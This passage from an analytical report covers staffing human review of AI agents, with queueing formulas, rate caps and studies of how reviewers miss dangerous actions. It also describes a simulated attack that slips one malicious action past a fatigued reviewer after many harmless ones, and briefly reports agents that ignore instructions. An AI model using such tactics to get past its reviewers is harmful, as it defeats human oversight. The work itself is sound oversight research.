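Srikumar and Nguyen conclude that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume and complexity at which companies now deploy them. They report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files or making transactions, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents use. Zhu and Cai find a similar imbalance in the research, where the evidence that agents are becoming more able to act is stronger than the evidence that they can recover from errors or that their work can be verified. These findings don't rule out a workable system for one company's invoices, but they give reason to doubt that a bank could buy an equivalent system ready-made for thousands of varied tasks.

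Invoices are relatively easy to review because the company knows the correct method, can hold a payment until five o'clock, and has orders and delivery notes that the agent did not write. An agent that explores a new market may have to devise its own method. The clerk's colleagues could still put a gate before each email or purchase it makes. But nobody could prepare a record with an entry for every necessary step, so the colleagues would have to repeat some of the agent's research to check its conclusions.

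## How many reviewers an agent needs and how fast it may run

Whether people can keep up with an agent depends on four quantities: how many actions it takes per hour, what share of them goes to a person, how long each review takes, and how many reviewers are working. Setting any three determines the fourth. The employer of the clerk who received three hundred payment requests a day had set everything except her review time, which left her at most 1.6 minutes per request, even if she did nothing else.

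### The capacity formula

The routed share is the fraction of an agent's actions that triage sends to a human reviewer. Reviewer utilization is the fraction of reviewers' working time that reviews take up. With a target for utilization, the fastest pace that reviewers can support is:

highest sustainable actions per hour = reviewers × reviews per reviewer-hour × target utilization ÷ routed share

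Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour, triage sends 2 per cent of them to a reviewer, and each review takes six minutes. The agent generates 20 reviews an hour, and a reviewer working without a pause could finish ten. Three reviewers who are each busy 75 per cent of the time finish 22.5 reviews an hour, which is enough for 1,125 actions, so the agent can run at full speed. If triage sends 10 per cent, the same three people can sustain only 225 actions an hour. The company must either run the agent at less than a quarter of its speed or put fourteen reviewers on duty.

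| Routed share | Most actions per hour with three reviewers | Reviewers needed for 1,000 actions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,250 | 2 |
| 2% | 1,125 | 3 |
| 5% | 450 | 7 |
| 10% | 225 | 14 |
| 100% | 22.5 | 134 |

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the same limit for institutions such as patent offices, where the number of items times the review time each needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Beyond that limit, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention than the institution requires.

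An employer can run an agent faster without hiring more reviewers by sending fewer of its actions to review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Cutting the reviewed share from 10 to 2 per cent multiplies the permitted speed by five, but the formula does not account for whether the unreviewed actions are harmless. Managers therefore have a strong reason to loosen the criteria for review when they are short of staff. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents hand over to a person when staffing is tight.

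The employer can also shorten the reviews. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors who either confirm an AI system's diagnosis in five minutes or make their own in ten. With fifty patients an hour, the platform needs at least five doctors if they confirm and nine if they diagnose. If the quick method is right 90 per cent of the time and the slow one 95 per cent, confirming leads to five wrong diagnoses an hour instead of 2.5. Xiao assumes these figures rather than measuring them, but an employer that cuts review time should expect to trade some accuracy for fewer staff.

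### Why reviewers need spare time

Three reviewers could finish thirty reviews an hour if they never paused, but they would have no spare time to clear the backlog that builds up when many requests arrive at once or some reviews take longer than others. A target of 75 per cent leaves them time to catch up.

Operations researchers commonly estimate the resulting delay with the Erlang C model, which is also a standard tool for staffing call centres. It takes four steps, shown here for three reviewers and 20 requests an hour:

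- The workload *a* is the number of requests per hour times the hours each review takes. Here *a* = 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the requests would keep two people fully busy.
- Utilization is *a* divided by the number of reviewers *N*. Here it is 2/3.
- The chance that a request has to wait is *X* ÷ (*S* + *X*). *X* is (*a*^*N* ÷ *N*!) ÷ (1 − utilization), and *S* is the sum 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + …, ending with *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!. Here *X* = 4 and *S* = 5, so the chance is 4/9.
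- The average wait is that chance divided by the difference between the reviews the team could finish in an hour and the requests that arrive. Here it is (4/9) ÷ (30 − 20) of an hour, or about 2.7 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Utilization of three reviewers | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 2.7 minutes |
| 22.5 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 6.5 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 16 minutes |
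| 28 | 93% | 26 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 56 minutes |

Going from 20 to 28 requests an hour raises the workload by 40 per cent and the wait almost tenfold. The decision cycle, which runs from when an agent proposes an action to when the action takes effect, grows from under nine minutes to 32, including the six-minute review. At thirty requests an hour or more, the queue for our three reviewers never reaches a stable length. Xiao finds the same pattern for teams of six, ten and fifteen, with modest delays below about 80 per cent utilization and a steep rise above it.

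Because the wait rises so steeply, adding a fourth reviewer would cut it from 26 minutes to about two. Larger teams also have shorter waits when each reviewer is equally busy. Thirty reviewers with 280 requests an hour are as busy as three with 28, but requests wait less than two minutes on average because one of the thirty is usually about to finish. A lone reviewer who is busy only two-thirds of the time keeps requests waiting twelve minutes. Departments that pool their reviewers can therefore keep them busier without long delays, provided the reviewers understand one another's work and can stand the pace.

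The Erlang C model rests on several assumptions:

- requests arrive at random around a steady average rate;
- review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones;
- the reviewers are equally fast, share one queue and handle one request at a time;
- no request leaves the queue before its review, and none comes back afterwards.

Agents can break all of these except perhaps the third. If an agent processes a whole mailbox at nine o'clock and sends its 20 requests at once, the requests wait an average of about 15 minutes instead of 2.7.

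Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a review team as a single server and find that the average wait is proportional to (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2, where *c*² is the variance of the time each task takes divided by the square of its mean. Under the exponential assumption, *c*² is 1. If nine reviews in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33, the mean is still six minutes, but *c*² is 2.25 and the wait is about 60 per cent longer. For our three reviewers, the average wait would rise from 26 minutes to roughly 43.

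Bartolucci and Vivo are most concerned with errors that a reviewer misses and that come back to the same team as repairs. If one in ten of our 28 requests an hour came back each time, the reviewers would face 31 an hour and could never catch up. An agent that resubmits refused requests has a similar effect. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of call centres for US food benefits, compares its own model with Erlang A, a relative of Erlang C that assumes callers who give up never ring again. Real callers do ring again, and in one comparison Erlang A gave a staffing level 84 per cent lower than the model that included these repeat calls. A company planning its review staff should count resubmissions as new requests or forbid the agent to make them.

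### Too many requests for the reviewers

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove that an organisation can resolve some overloads only by hiring more reviewers or taking on less work. In their model, the organisation decides how much risk it will accept from actions that no person reviews, and every action above that level must go to a reviewer. If the resulting load exceeds the number of reviewers times the rate at which each one works, either the queue grows without limit or the organisation breaks its own safety rule.

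Whether reviewers can keep up in the long run depends on the average load across good and bad periods. Suppose an agent usually needs 20 reviews an hour, but needs 60 during the fifth of the time when its model is unreliable, perhaps because suppliers have changed their invoice formats. The average is 28 an hour, which three reviewers can just manage if together they handle 30. But during an eight-hour unreliable period the backlog grows by 30 an hour to 240 requests, and the team then needs about 24 working hours at the normal load to clear it. While requests are waiting, the agent must either pause or act without review.

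Within the limit, Wang and Rachev recommend a "backlog rule": as the queue lengthens, raise the level of risk at which an action goes to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, reach a similar result for a language model that can either give its answer or pass the question to an expert. The best policy passes on any question for which the model's chance of being right is below this threshold:

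threshold = 1 − (full cost of one more review ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

The full cost of a review includes the delay it causes for later questions. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a review costs 10 when the experts are idle, the system should send them every answer with less than a 90 per cent chance of being right. If a long queue raises the cost of a review to 30, the threshold falls to 70 per cent.

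Saketos and colleagues also show how a system can learn its own accuracy while it works. The system gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it, so after a few lucky successes it could wrongly stop sending a type of question to experts and never get the feedback to correct this. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence, so it sends more cases to experts at the start. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue for expert review into account made no difference when experts kept up, but greatly reduced avoidable costs when they did not. The method assumes that experts are always right.

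Reviewing less in a busy hour is sensible when mistakes cause known, modest losses. It is a poor rule for payments to new bank accounts, because a fraudster can wait for a busy hour or create one. Reviewers may also relax their standards without being told to. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who wants to minimise total delay and error will examine fewer outputs when the queue is long, and spend less time on those that still look risky.

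Sending more actions to a reviewer can also let more dangerous ones through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer checking 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until requests exceed a set capacity. Each further request then lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when software sent everything to the reviewer, compared with 42 per cent when it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions.

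The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which has no term for rest, and Turan does not present it as a finding about real people. Both failure rates are very high, partly because the software scored the hard cases badly. The simulation does plausibly suggest that an attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by sending harmless actions first. When the software routed most harmless actions to the reviewer, an attacker who placed one malicious action after 50 harmless ones succeeded 40 per cent of the time. When it routed about a quarter of them, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about a hundred harmless actions. A company should therefore limit the number of requests that any outsider can trigger.

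### Ways to slow a decision cycle

If hiring more reviewers is too slow and reviewing less is too dangerous, the company has to slow the agent. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), by the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg, lists "intentional bottlenecks" such as mandatory delays, rate limits and approval by several people. These methods are simple, but Bloomberg doubts they will last, because he expects businesses to want faster automation and overrule whoever is in charge of governance.

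A rate cap limits how many actions an agent may take in an hour. A fixed cap of 1,125 suits our three reviewers on an average day, but not when one of them is ill or triage sends them more actions than usual. Tying the cap to the length of the queue is safer. When all three are busy, they finish a review every two minutes on average, so a request that joins behind nine others waits about twenty minutes. If that is the longest acceptable wait, then once ten requests are waiting, the software should stop the agent from proposing more actions that need review. The agent can continue with work that doesn't need review.

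Naito proposes to cap reviewers' load rather than the number of requests. A cap on requests counts a two-line change the same as a fifty-page contract. Naito would estimate the load from features that software can count without judging the content, such as pages, claims and references. Nobody has tested how well such an estimate predicts reviewers' effort. A company could start with its own records of how long each kind of review took.

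A fixed holding period delays every action of a certain kind, for example by making any change to a supplier's bank details wait four hours before it takes effect. This gives reviewers time to handle a burst of requests. If 60 arrive together and three reviewers need about two hours to clear them, a four-hour hold leaves about two hours to spare. The hold also gives the supplier time to object to a change it didn't request. It doesn't fix a permanent overload, because the same number of requests still arrives each day. As at an approval gate, an action must not go ahead just because no reviewer has responded.

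A batch window releases actions together at set times, as with the invoice company's five o'clock payments. Reviewers can compare the items in a batch and notice patterns. However, they have at most ten minutes to check an item that arrives at ten to five, compared with all day for one that arrives in the morning. The company can fix this by accepting nothing for that day's batch after three o'clock, which gives its three reviewers two hours to clear up to 60 outstanding requests before the money leaves.

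When several agents share reviewers, the company can pause the less urgent ones. Suppose an agent that pays invoices sends 20 requests an hour, and another that tidies the supplier database sends eight. Pausing the second cuts the average wait from 26 minutes back to 2.7. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how many sub-agents may run at once and how often they may call outside software. These limits stop one task from multiplying into many.

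Slowing the decision cycle doesn't have to leave an agent idle. Wang and colleagues model several agents that each lack one piece of information and share a person who answers at most one question at a time. An agent can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if they do. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 per cent chance, so at some point asking the person is better.

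An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person can answer while it works. But its question may delay another agent's, and Wang and colleagues show that, for this reason, no ranking based on each agent separately gives the best order. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases, it reduced total cost by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules. It needs good estimates of the search probabilities and assumes that every answer is correct. The saving is useful but much smaller than the effect of changing the routed share from 10 to 2 per cent.

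### When overload must trigger a response

These methods work only if someone notices the overload and has to act on it. Reid and colleagues propose a rule for this in their framework for multi-agent systems, published in August 2026. For each level of risk, an organisation sets the maximum review load that one reviewer can sustain in a given period. If the load exceeds that limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The options do not include letting reviewers rush or, as in Wang and Rachev's method, raising the threshold for review as the queue grows. The framework is non-binding guidance and leaves organisations to choose the limits.

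To detect overload, Reid and colleagues would track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, review time per request, the share of actions sent for review, how often reviewers override the agent, and how many seeded errors they catch. For instance, if our three reviewers clear 45 requests an hour, the queue will look healthy, but the review time will show four minutes per request when each should take six.

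In our example, the company might set the limit at 7.5 reviews per reviewer-hour and the longest wait at twenty minutes. Delays and pauses should be automatic because a burst of requests arrives in seconds, and it takes weeks to hire and train a reviewer.

Over several years, the choice between hiring reviewers and capping the agent's speed depends on how fast the review load grows. Naito shows that if the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff delays this by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time until the load exceeds capacity. Hiring can keep up indefinitely only if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

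Naito applies this result to institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and journals. In 2026, for instance, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. A company that runs its own agents has an easier task because it decides how much work they do. But the result does apply to the company's incoming invoices and queries if suppliers' agents can send an unlimited number.

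### Checking a sample afterwards

When 2 per cent of actions are routed to reviewers, 980 of every 1,000 take effect without human review. The company can check a random sample of these afterwards. If a fraction *p* of them are bad and reviewers recognise every bad one they see, the chance that *n* reviews find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1 per cent are bad, 299 reviews give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and take about 30 hours at six minutes each.

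The sample has to be larger because reviewers miss some bad actions. If they recognise only 60 per cent of them, each review has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding one, and the company needs about 498 reviews, or 50 hours. The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the company would have to measure its own reviewers' rate by planting errors for them to find. The calculation also assumes that the actions are chosen at random, so it doesn't hold if the reviewers look only at the morning's work or at cases the agent selects.

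Sampling suits actions that people can reverse, because finding one mistake helps them find and correct the others. Suppose the agent files 1 per cent of invoices under the wrong heading. At 20 an hour, 299 sampled reviews take about 15 hours. In that time the agent takes 15,000 actions and makes about 150 mistakes. Once a reviewer has seen one, a programmer can search for the same pattern and refile all the affected invoices. If the agent were deleting customer records without a backup, the reviewer would find the problem only after the records were gone.

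Rare faults also take a long time to find. If one action in 10,000 is bad, reviewers need to check almost 30,000 actions, or spend 3,000 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Sampling therefore cannot replace approval beforehand for rare, irreversible actions.

### A yearly staff budget

Reviewers' pay ranges from that of an accounts clerk to that of a lawyer or doctor. An agent that runs eight hours a day for 250 days a year runs for 2,000 hours. If each hour a reviewer is on duty costs the employer €50, including leave, taxes and equipment, keeping three reviewers on duty throughout costs 3 × 2,000 × €50, or €300,000. If the agent takes two million actions in that time and reviewers examine 40,000 of them, review costs €7.50 per action examined, or 15 cents per action taken.

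| Agent's pace and hours | Routed share | Reviewers on duty | Yearly cost | Cost per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 actions an hour, office hours | 2% | 3 | €300,000 | €0.15 |
| 1,000 actions an hour, office hours | 10% | 14 | €1,400,000 | €0.70 |
| 225 actions an hour, office hours | 10% | 3 | €300,000 | €0.67 |
| 1,000 actions an hour, day and night | 2% | 3 | €1,314,000 | €0.15 |

The budget is measured in hours on duty rather than number of employees. If each employee is available for 1,700 hours a year after leave, illness and training, the company needs four employees to keep three on duty in office hours, and sixteen to keep three on duty day and night. Night cover is a large commitment for a small company, which could instead let the agent work at night only on tasks that need no review.

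A monthly sample of 498 actions would add about 600 hours a year, or €30,000 if the company paid for those hours separately. Reviewers could do this work when the queue is empty, because a sample can wait. That would raise their utilization from 67 to 77 per cent, just above the target, and take up time when they might otherwise rest. The budget also leaves out supervisors, second reviews and the software.

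If a clerk would take two minutes over each action without the agent, two million actions would take about 66,700 hours and cost €3.3 million. The €300,000 for reviewing 2 per cent of them is less than a tenth of that. At 75 per cent utilization, each six-minute review uses eight minutes of paid time, so review alone costs as much as doing the work by hand once triage routes a quarter of the actions to reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks, and if review and expected repairs together take less human time than the manual work. If 1 per cent of the agent's actions go wrong and each takes an hour to repair, the break-even share of actions sent to review falls from 25 to 17.5 per cent.

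These figures support the budget thesis for agents that do many routine things and few consequential ones. Such an agent can run fast with a small review team, so an employer that provides no real review saves only a modest amount compared with what the agent already saves it. The figures support the thesis much less for an agent whose actions mostly need judgement, because slowing it down reduces the total bill but not the cost of each action. The results also depend on how long a reviewer needs to find a fault. If that takes twelve minutes instead of six, three reviewers can keep up with only about 560 actions an hour when 2 per cent are routed to them, and the break-even share, before repairs, drops to one action in eight.

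## Whether reviewers catch more errors when given time and tools

A staffing plan that allows six minutes per review works only if reviewers can find the errors in that time. If the budget thesis is right, reviewers with time, training and good tools should catch many more errors than hurried ones. If attention is a hard limit, both groups should miss most errors. Recent studies of people overseeing AI agents support each side in part. People caught more errors when they had strong tools or knew the subject well. But when dangerous requests were mixed into a stream of routine ones, people approved most of the dangerous ones, even near the start. None of these studies assigned reviewers different amounts of time or varied the number of reviewers, so none directly tests the budget thesis's main prediction.

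### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, a decline in monitoring after a long run of successes. A clerk shows automation bias by noticing an odd rush fee but paying it because the agent marked the invoice as correct, whereas a complacent clerk no longer opens the invoices.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem she called the ironies of automation. Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. But people learn a job, and stay good at it, by doing the routine part. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more the system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. A clerk who enters sixty invoices a day knows what each supplier's invoices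 normally look like. If an agent enters them and she sees only the doubtful ones, she gradually loses the knowledge she would compare them with.

Both sides of the dispute can use Bainbridge's argument. An employer can pay for practice if reviewers miss errors because they are out of practice, but extra paid hours may achieve little if reviewers miss errors because nobody stays alert for a fault that appears once a month.

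### Approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. That figure does not measure how many errors they caught, because a user may reject a sound plan out of preference. It does suggest that people engage more with a proposal whose purpose they can see than with a single command.

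Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study measuring how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

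Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Part of the decline may therefore have another cause, such as hasty testers reaching 50 prompts more often than careful ones.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Even if an employer paid for enough breaks to keep its reviewers as alert as they were at the start, they would still be a poor safeguard.

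The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own code and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. A developer protecting her company's database would probably do better, though the trial cannot show how much better. But users often forgo approval checks even on their own projects. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking.

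The trial measured how people respond to a bare approval prompt, in conditions much like those of the clerk with three hundred requests a day. Anthropic did not test better displays, training, longer review times or smaller workloads, so the result is weak evidence about the clerk who reviews fifteen invoices with the order and delivery note in front of her.

### Time spent on hidden faults

To study a harder kind of review, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement of the task. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and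 did not guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. An employer therefore cannot identify reviews that missed defects by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing the budget thesis, but participants chose how long to spend. Extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have taken longer because they had found it and had to repair it.

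In the tasks where participants caught the defect, they spent about 6.7 minutes not typing (62 per cent of their time), against about 2.5 minutes (42 per cent) where they missed it. Most of the extra time therefore went on something other than typing, which may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to make the repair. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they said they had checked more thoroughly in the task where they caught it. The difference between catching and missing a defect is therefore not only a difference between careful and careless people. To measure the effect of time itself, researchers would need to randomly give reviewers, say, two, six or twelve minutes to check the same faulty code.

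Some faults were far harder to see than others. Participants caught the defect in 75 per cent of attempts at a billing task but in only 8 per cent of attempts at another task. A company that tests its reviewers with easy planted errors could badly overestimate how many real errors they catch.

More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. The trend is plausible, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. On this evidence, a company should choose reviewers for their skill at the work rather than their experience with agents.

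### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

In the interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, people said an obvious failure could jolt them into paying attention. One had been shaken when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. If the effect lasts, a company could use seeded errors to keep reviewers alert as well as to test them.

The experiment gives limited evidence that seeing a failure makes reviewers more alert. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Over the whole session, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real,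 it seems to fade within a single task, so a company would have to plant errors very often to keep reviewers alert this way.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their own solutions had performed, which may have helped more. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' confidence was still no guide to which defects they had resolved and which they had missed. But feedback costs little, and a company that tests reviewers with seeded errors already has the results to share.

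### What experienced developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society primer and the position paper with Mitchell. Most of the developers had years of experience and worked for well-resourced firms, and money and computing costs hardly affected how they oversaw agents. In those respects they resemble the well-supported reviewers in the budget thesis, though some still felt pressed for time.

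The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, but often with one of four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done;
- treating a passed test as proof that the code was correct;
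- skimming the code, the agent's reasons or a summary of the changes;
- trusting the agent in areas they did not know well.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Relying on tests can miss defects too, since every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed its tests.

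Plan review has a similar weakness. A plan is shorter than the code and states an intention that a developer can judge, which may be why Claude Code's users reject so many plans. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. The developers had seen agents ignore instructions or forget an important decision hours later, so somebody still has to check the result against the plan.

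The developers were able to review code carefully when they thought it worthwhile. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer's knowledge of it. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can follow. A supporter of the budget thesis could cite the developer who found that criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", since employers partly decide how fast developers have to move.

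Code reviews may also take longer than a staffing plan allows. When an agent corrects a mistake, it may change other parts of the code, so the developers felt they had to review everything again. If a change needs three rounds of six minutes each, the review takes eighteen minutes, and the team can handle only a third as many changes as it could with one round each. A planner who counts only the time per round will hire too few reviewers.

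Interviews with developers show that even skilled people with generous resources don't always read everything. But the interviews rely on people's own accounts of how they work, and don't measure how many errors developers miss.

### Explanations and deliberate friction

The evidence that explanations help reviewers is mixed. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite one study in which counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a system's answer, improved people's decisions. They cite another in which people relied on AI less when its answers expressed uncertainty in words. They also cite a warning that people can misread explanations. Mitchell and colleagues report research in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

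An explanation helps when it gives the reviewer something to check, and can do harm when it only makes the result look careful. In the invoice example, the clerk can check "the order lists 1,500 catalogues at €2.70" against the order itself, but "I have thoroughly compared the invoice with the order" gives her nothing specific to check.

Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before or while they receive a machine's help. For example, reviewers may have to record their own judgement first, which is called pre-commitment. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues group their experiment with studies of mostly artificial tasks, so it is less certain that the method would work on the fortieth review of an afternoon. Users may dislike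 such designs, and an employer would probably have to require them.

The layout of a screen can also use up a reviewer's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites for a user. In 14 of 16 tasks, people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as a subscription box that is already ticked. They often did this by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the two. An employer could fix this by buying a better interface.

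### Reviewers with an audit agent

The largest reported improvement comes from a tool that does part of the checking. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an agent for scientific research that saves a record of every query, result and code version. A separate audit agent can search this record, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis.

In their experiment, people had one hour to check a paper that the system had written and into which the researchers had inserted 36 errors. Some had only the paper and the code, while others could also question an audit agent. The share of reviewers' findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high in the group with the audit agent.

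Queen and colleagues also report that scientists with audit agents identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed by hand. If all the valid errors were among the 36 inserted ones, the unaided reviewers found at most two or three on average, because 14 times that number is about 36. One hour was evidently far too little time for them to check the work by hand. The budget thesis is right that conditions matter here, but the condition that differed between the two groups was the tool.

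The result is limited because the researchers tested their own system, and because the errors were inserted into a finished paper, which may make them easier to trace than errors that arise naturally. The reviewers' own contribution is also unclear. In a separate test without reviewers, an audit agent identified inserted errors with an F1 score of 96.5 per cent, which means it found most of the errors and raised few false alarms. Reviewers with access to such a tool may mostly have passed on what it found.

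In one of the case studies, an economist used the system to study home insurance in Florida. The economist had to correct it repeatedly between rounds because it kept trying to explain what had caused a trend when the task was only to describe it. Such an analysis can answer the wrong question even if its code has no errors.

### When reviewers know about a flaw but do not correct it

Time and tools help only if reviewers want to correct the errors they find. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with an AI system that gave discriminatory advice. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

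The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no AI advice, advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. Yet even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

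People can thus override a system often, and their decisions can still shift toward its bias. A high override rate doesn't prove that a company's oversight is good. The company also needs to know whether the overrides corrected the system's errors.

Participants had little reason to correct the bias. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following the system's advice. In later interviews, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers who know about a flaw but are not told to correct it. It does not show what reviewers would do if their pay or instructions rewarded fairness.

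Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared AI recommendations with the candidates recruiters picked from them, using a score that is higher when men and women are treated more equally. The recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone, and 0.791 after recruiters had reviewed them. NERDS, the research group that announced the study, adds that outcomes were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. Nobody assigned recruiters to deliberate for longer, so the extra deliberation may not be what made outcomes fairer. The time difference in the coding experiment has the same weakness. The study does show that professionals can reduce a system's bias in ordinary work.

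Both studies concern advice on single decisions, but an agent might search for candidates, write to them and schedule interviews. A bias could enter at any of those steps, and reviewers of a shortlist would not see the earlier ones.

### Losing the skill to review

If skilled programmers catch more defects, review should get worse as programmers lose skill. In the coding experiment, the gap between advanced and intermediate programmers was 18 percentage points. If Bainbridge is right, relying on agents could reduce an advanced programmer to the intermediate level over time.

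The evidence that using agents makes people worse at catching errors is still weak. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues about "getting rusty" at coding because AI now generated everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people became less able to notice abnormalities after using AI for long periods. But neither the coding experiment nor the developer interviews followed the same people over months to see whether they caught fewer errors, which an employer would need to know.

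Developers can also lose familiarity with a particular piece of work while keeping their general skill. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that changing something as small as a font size took a long time because the agent had written the code. An employer can preserve general skill with regular practice on any suitable task, but people stay familiar with a system only by doing some of the work on it. Both take paid hours, which reduces what the company saves by using the agent.

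### How an automated reviewer compares

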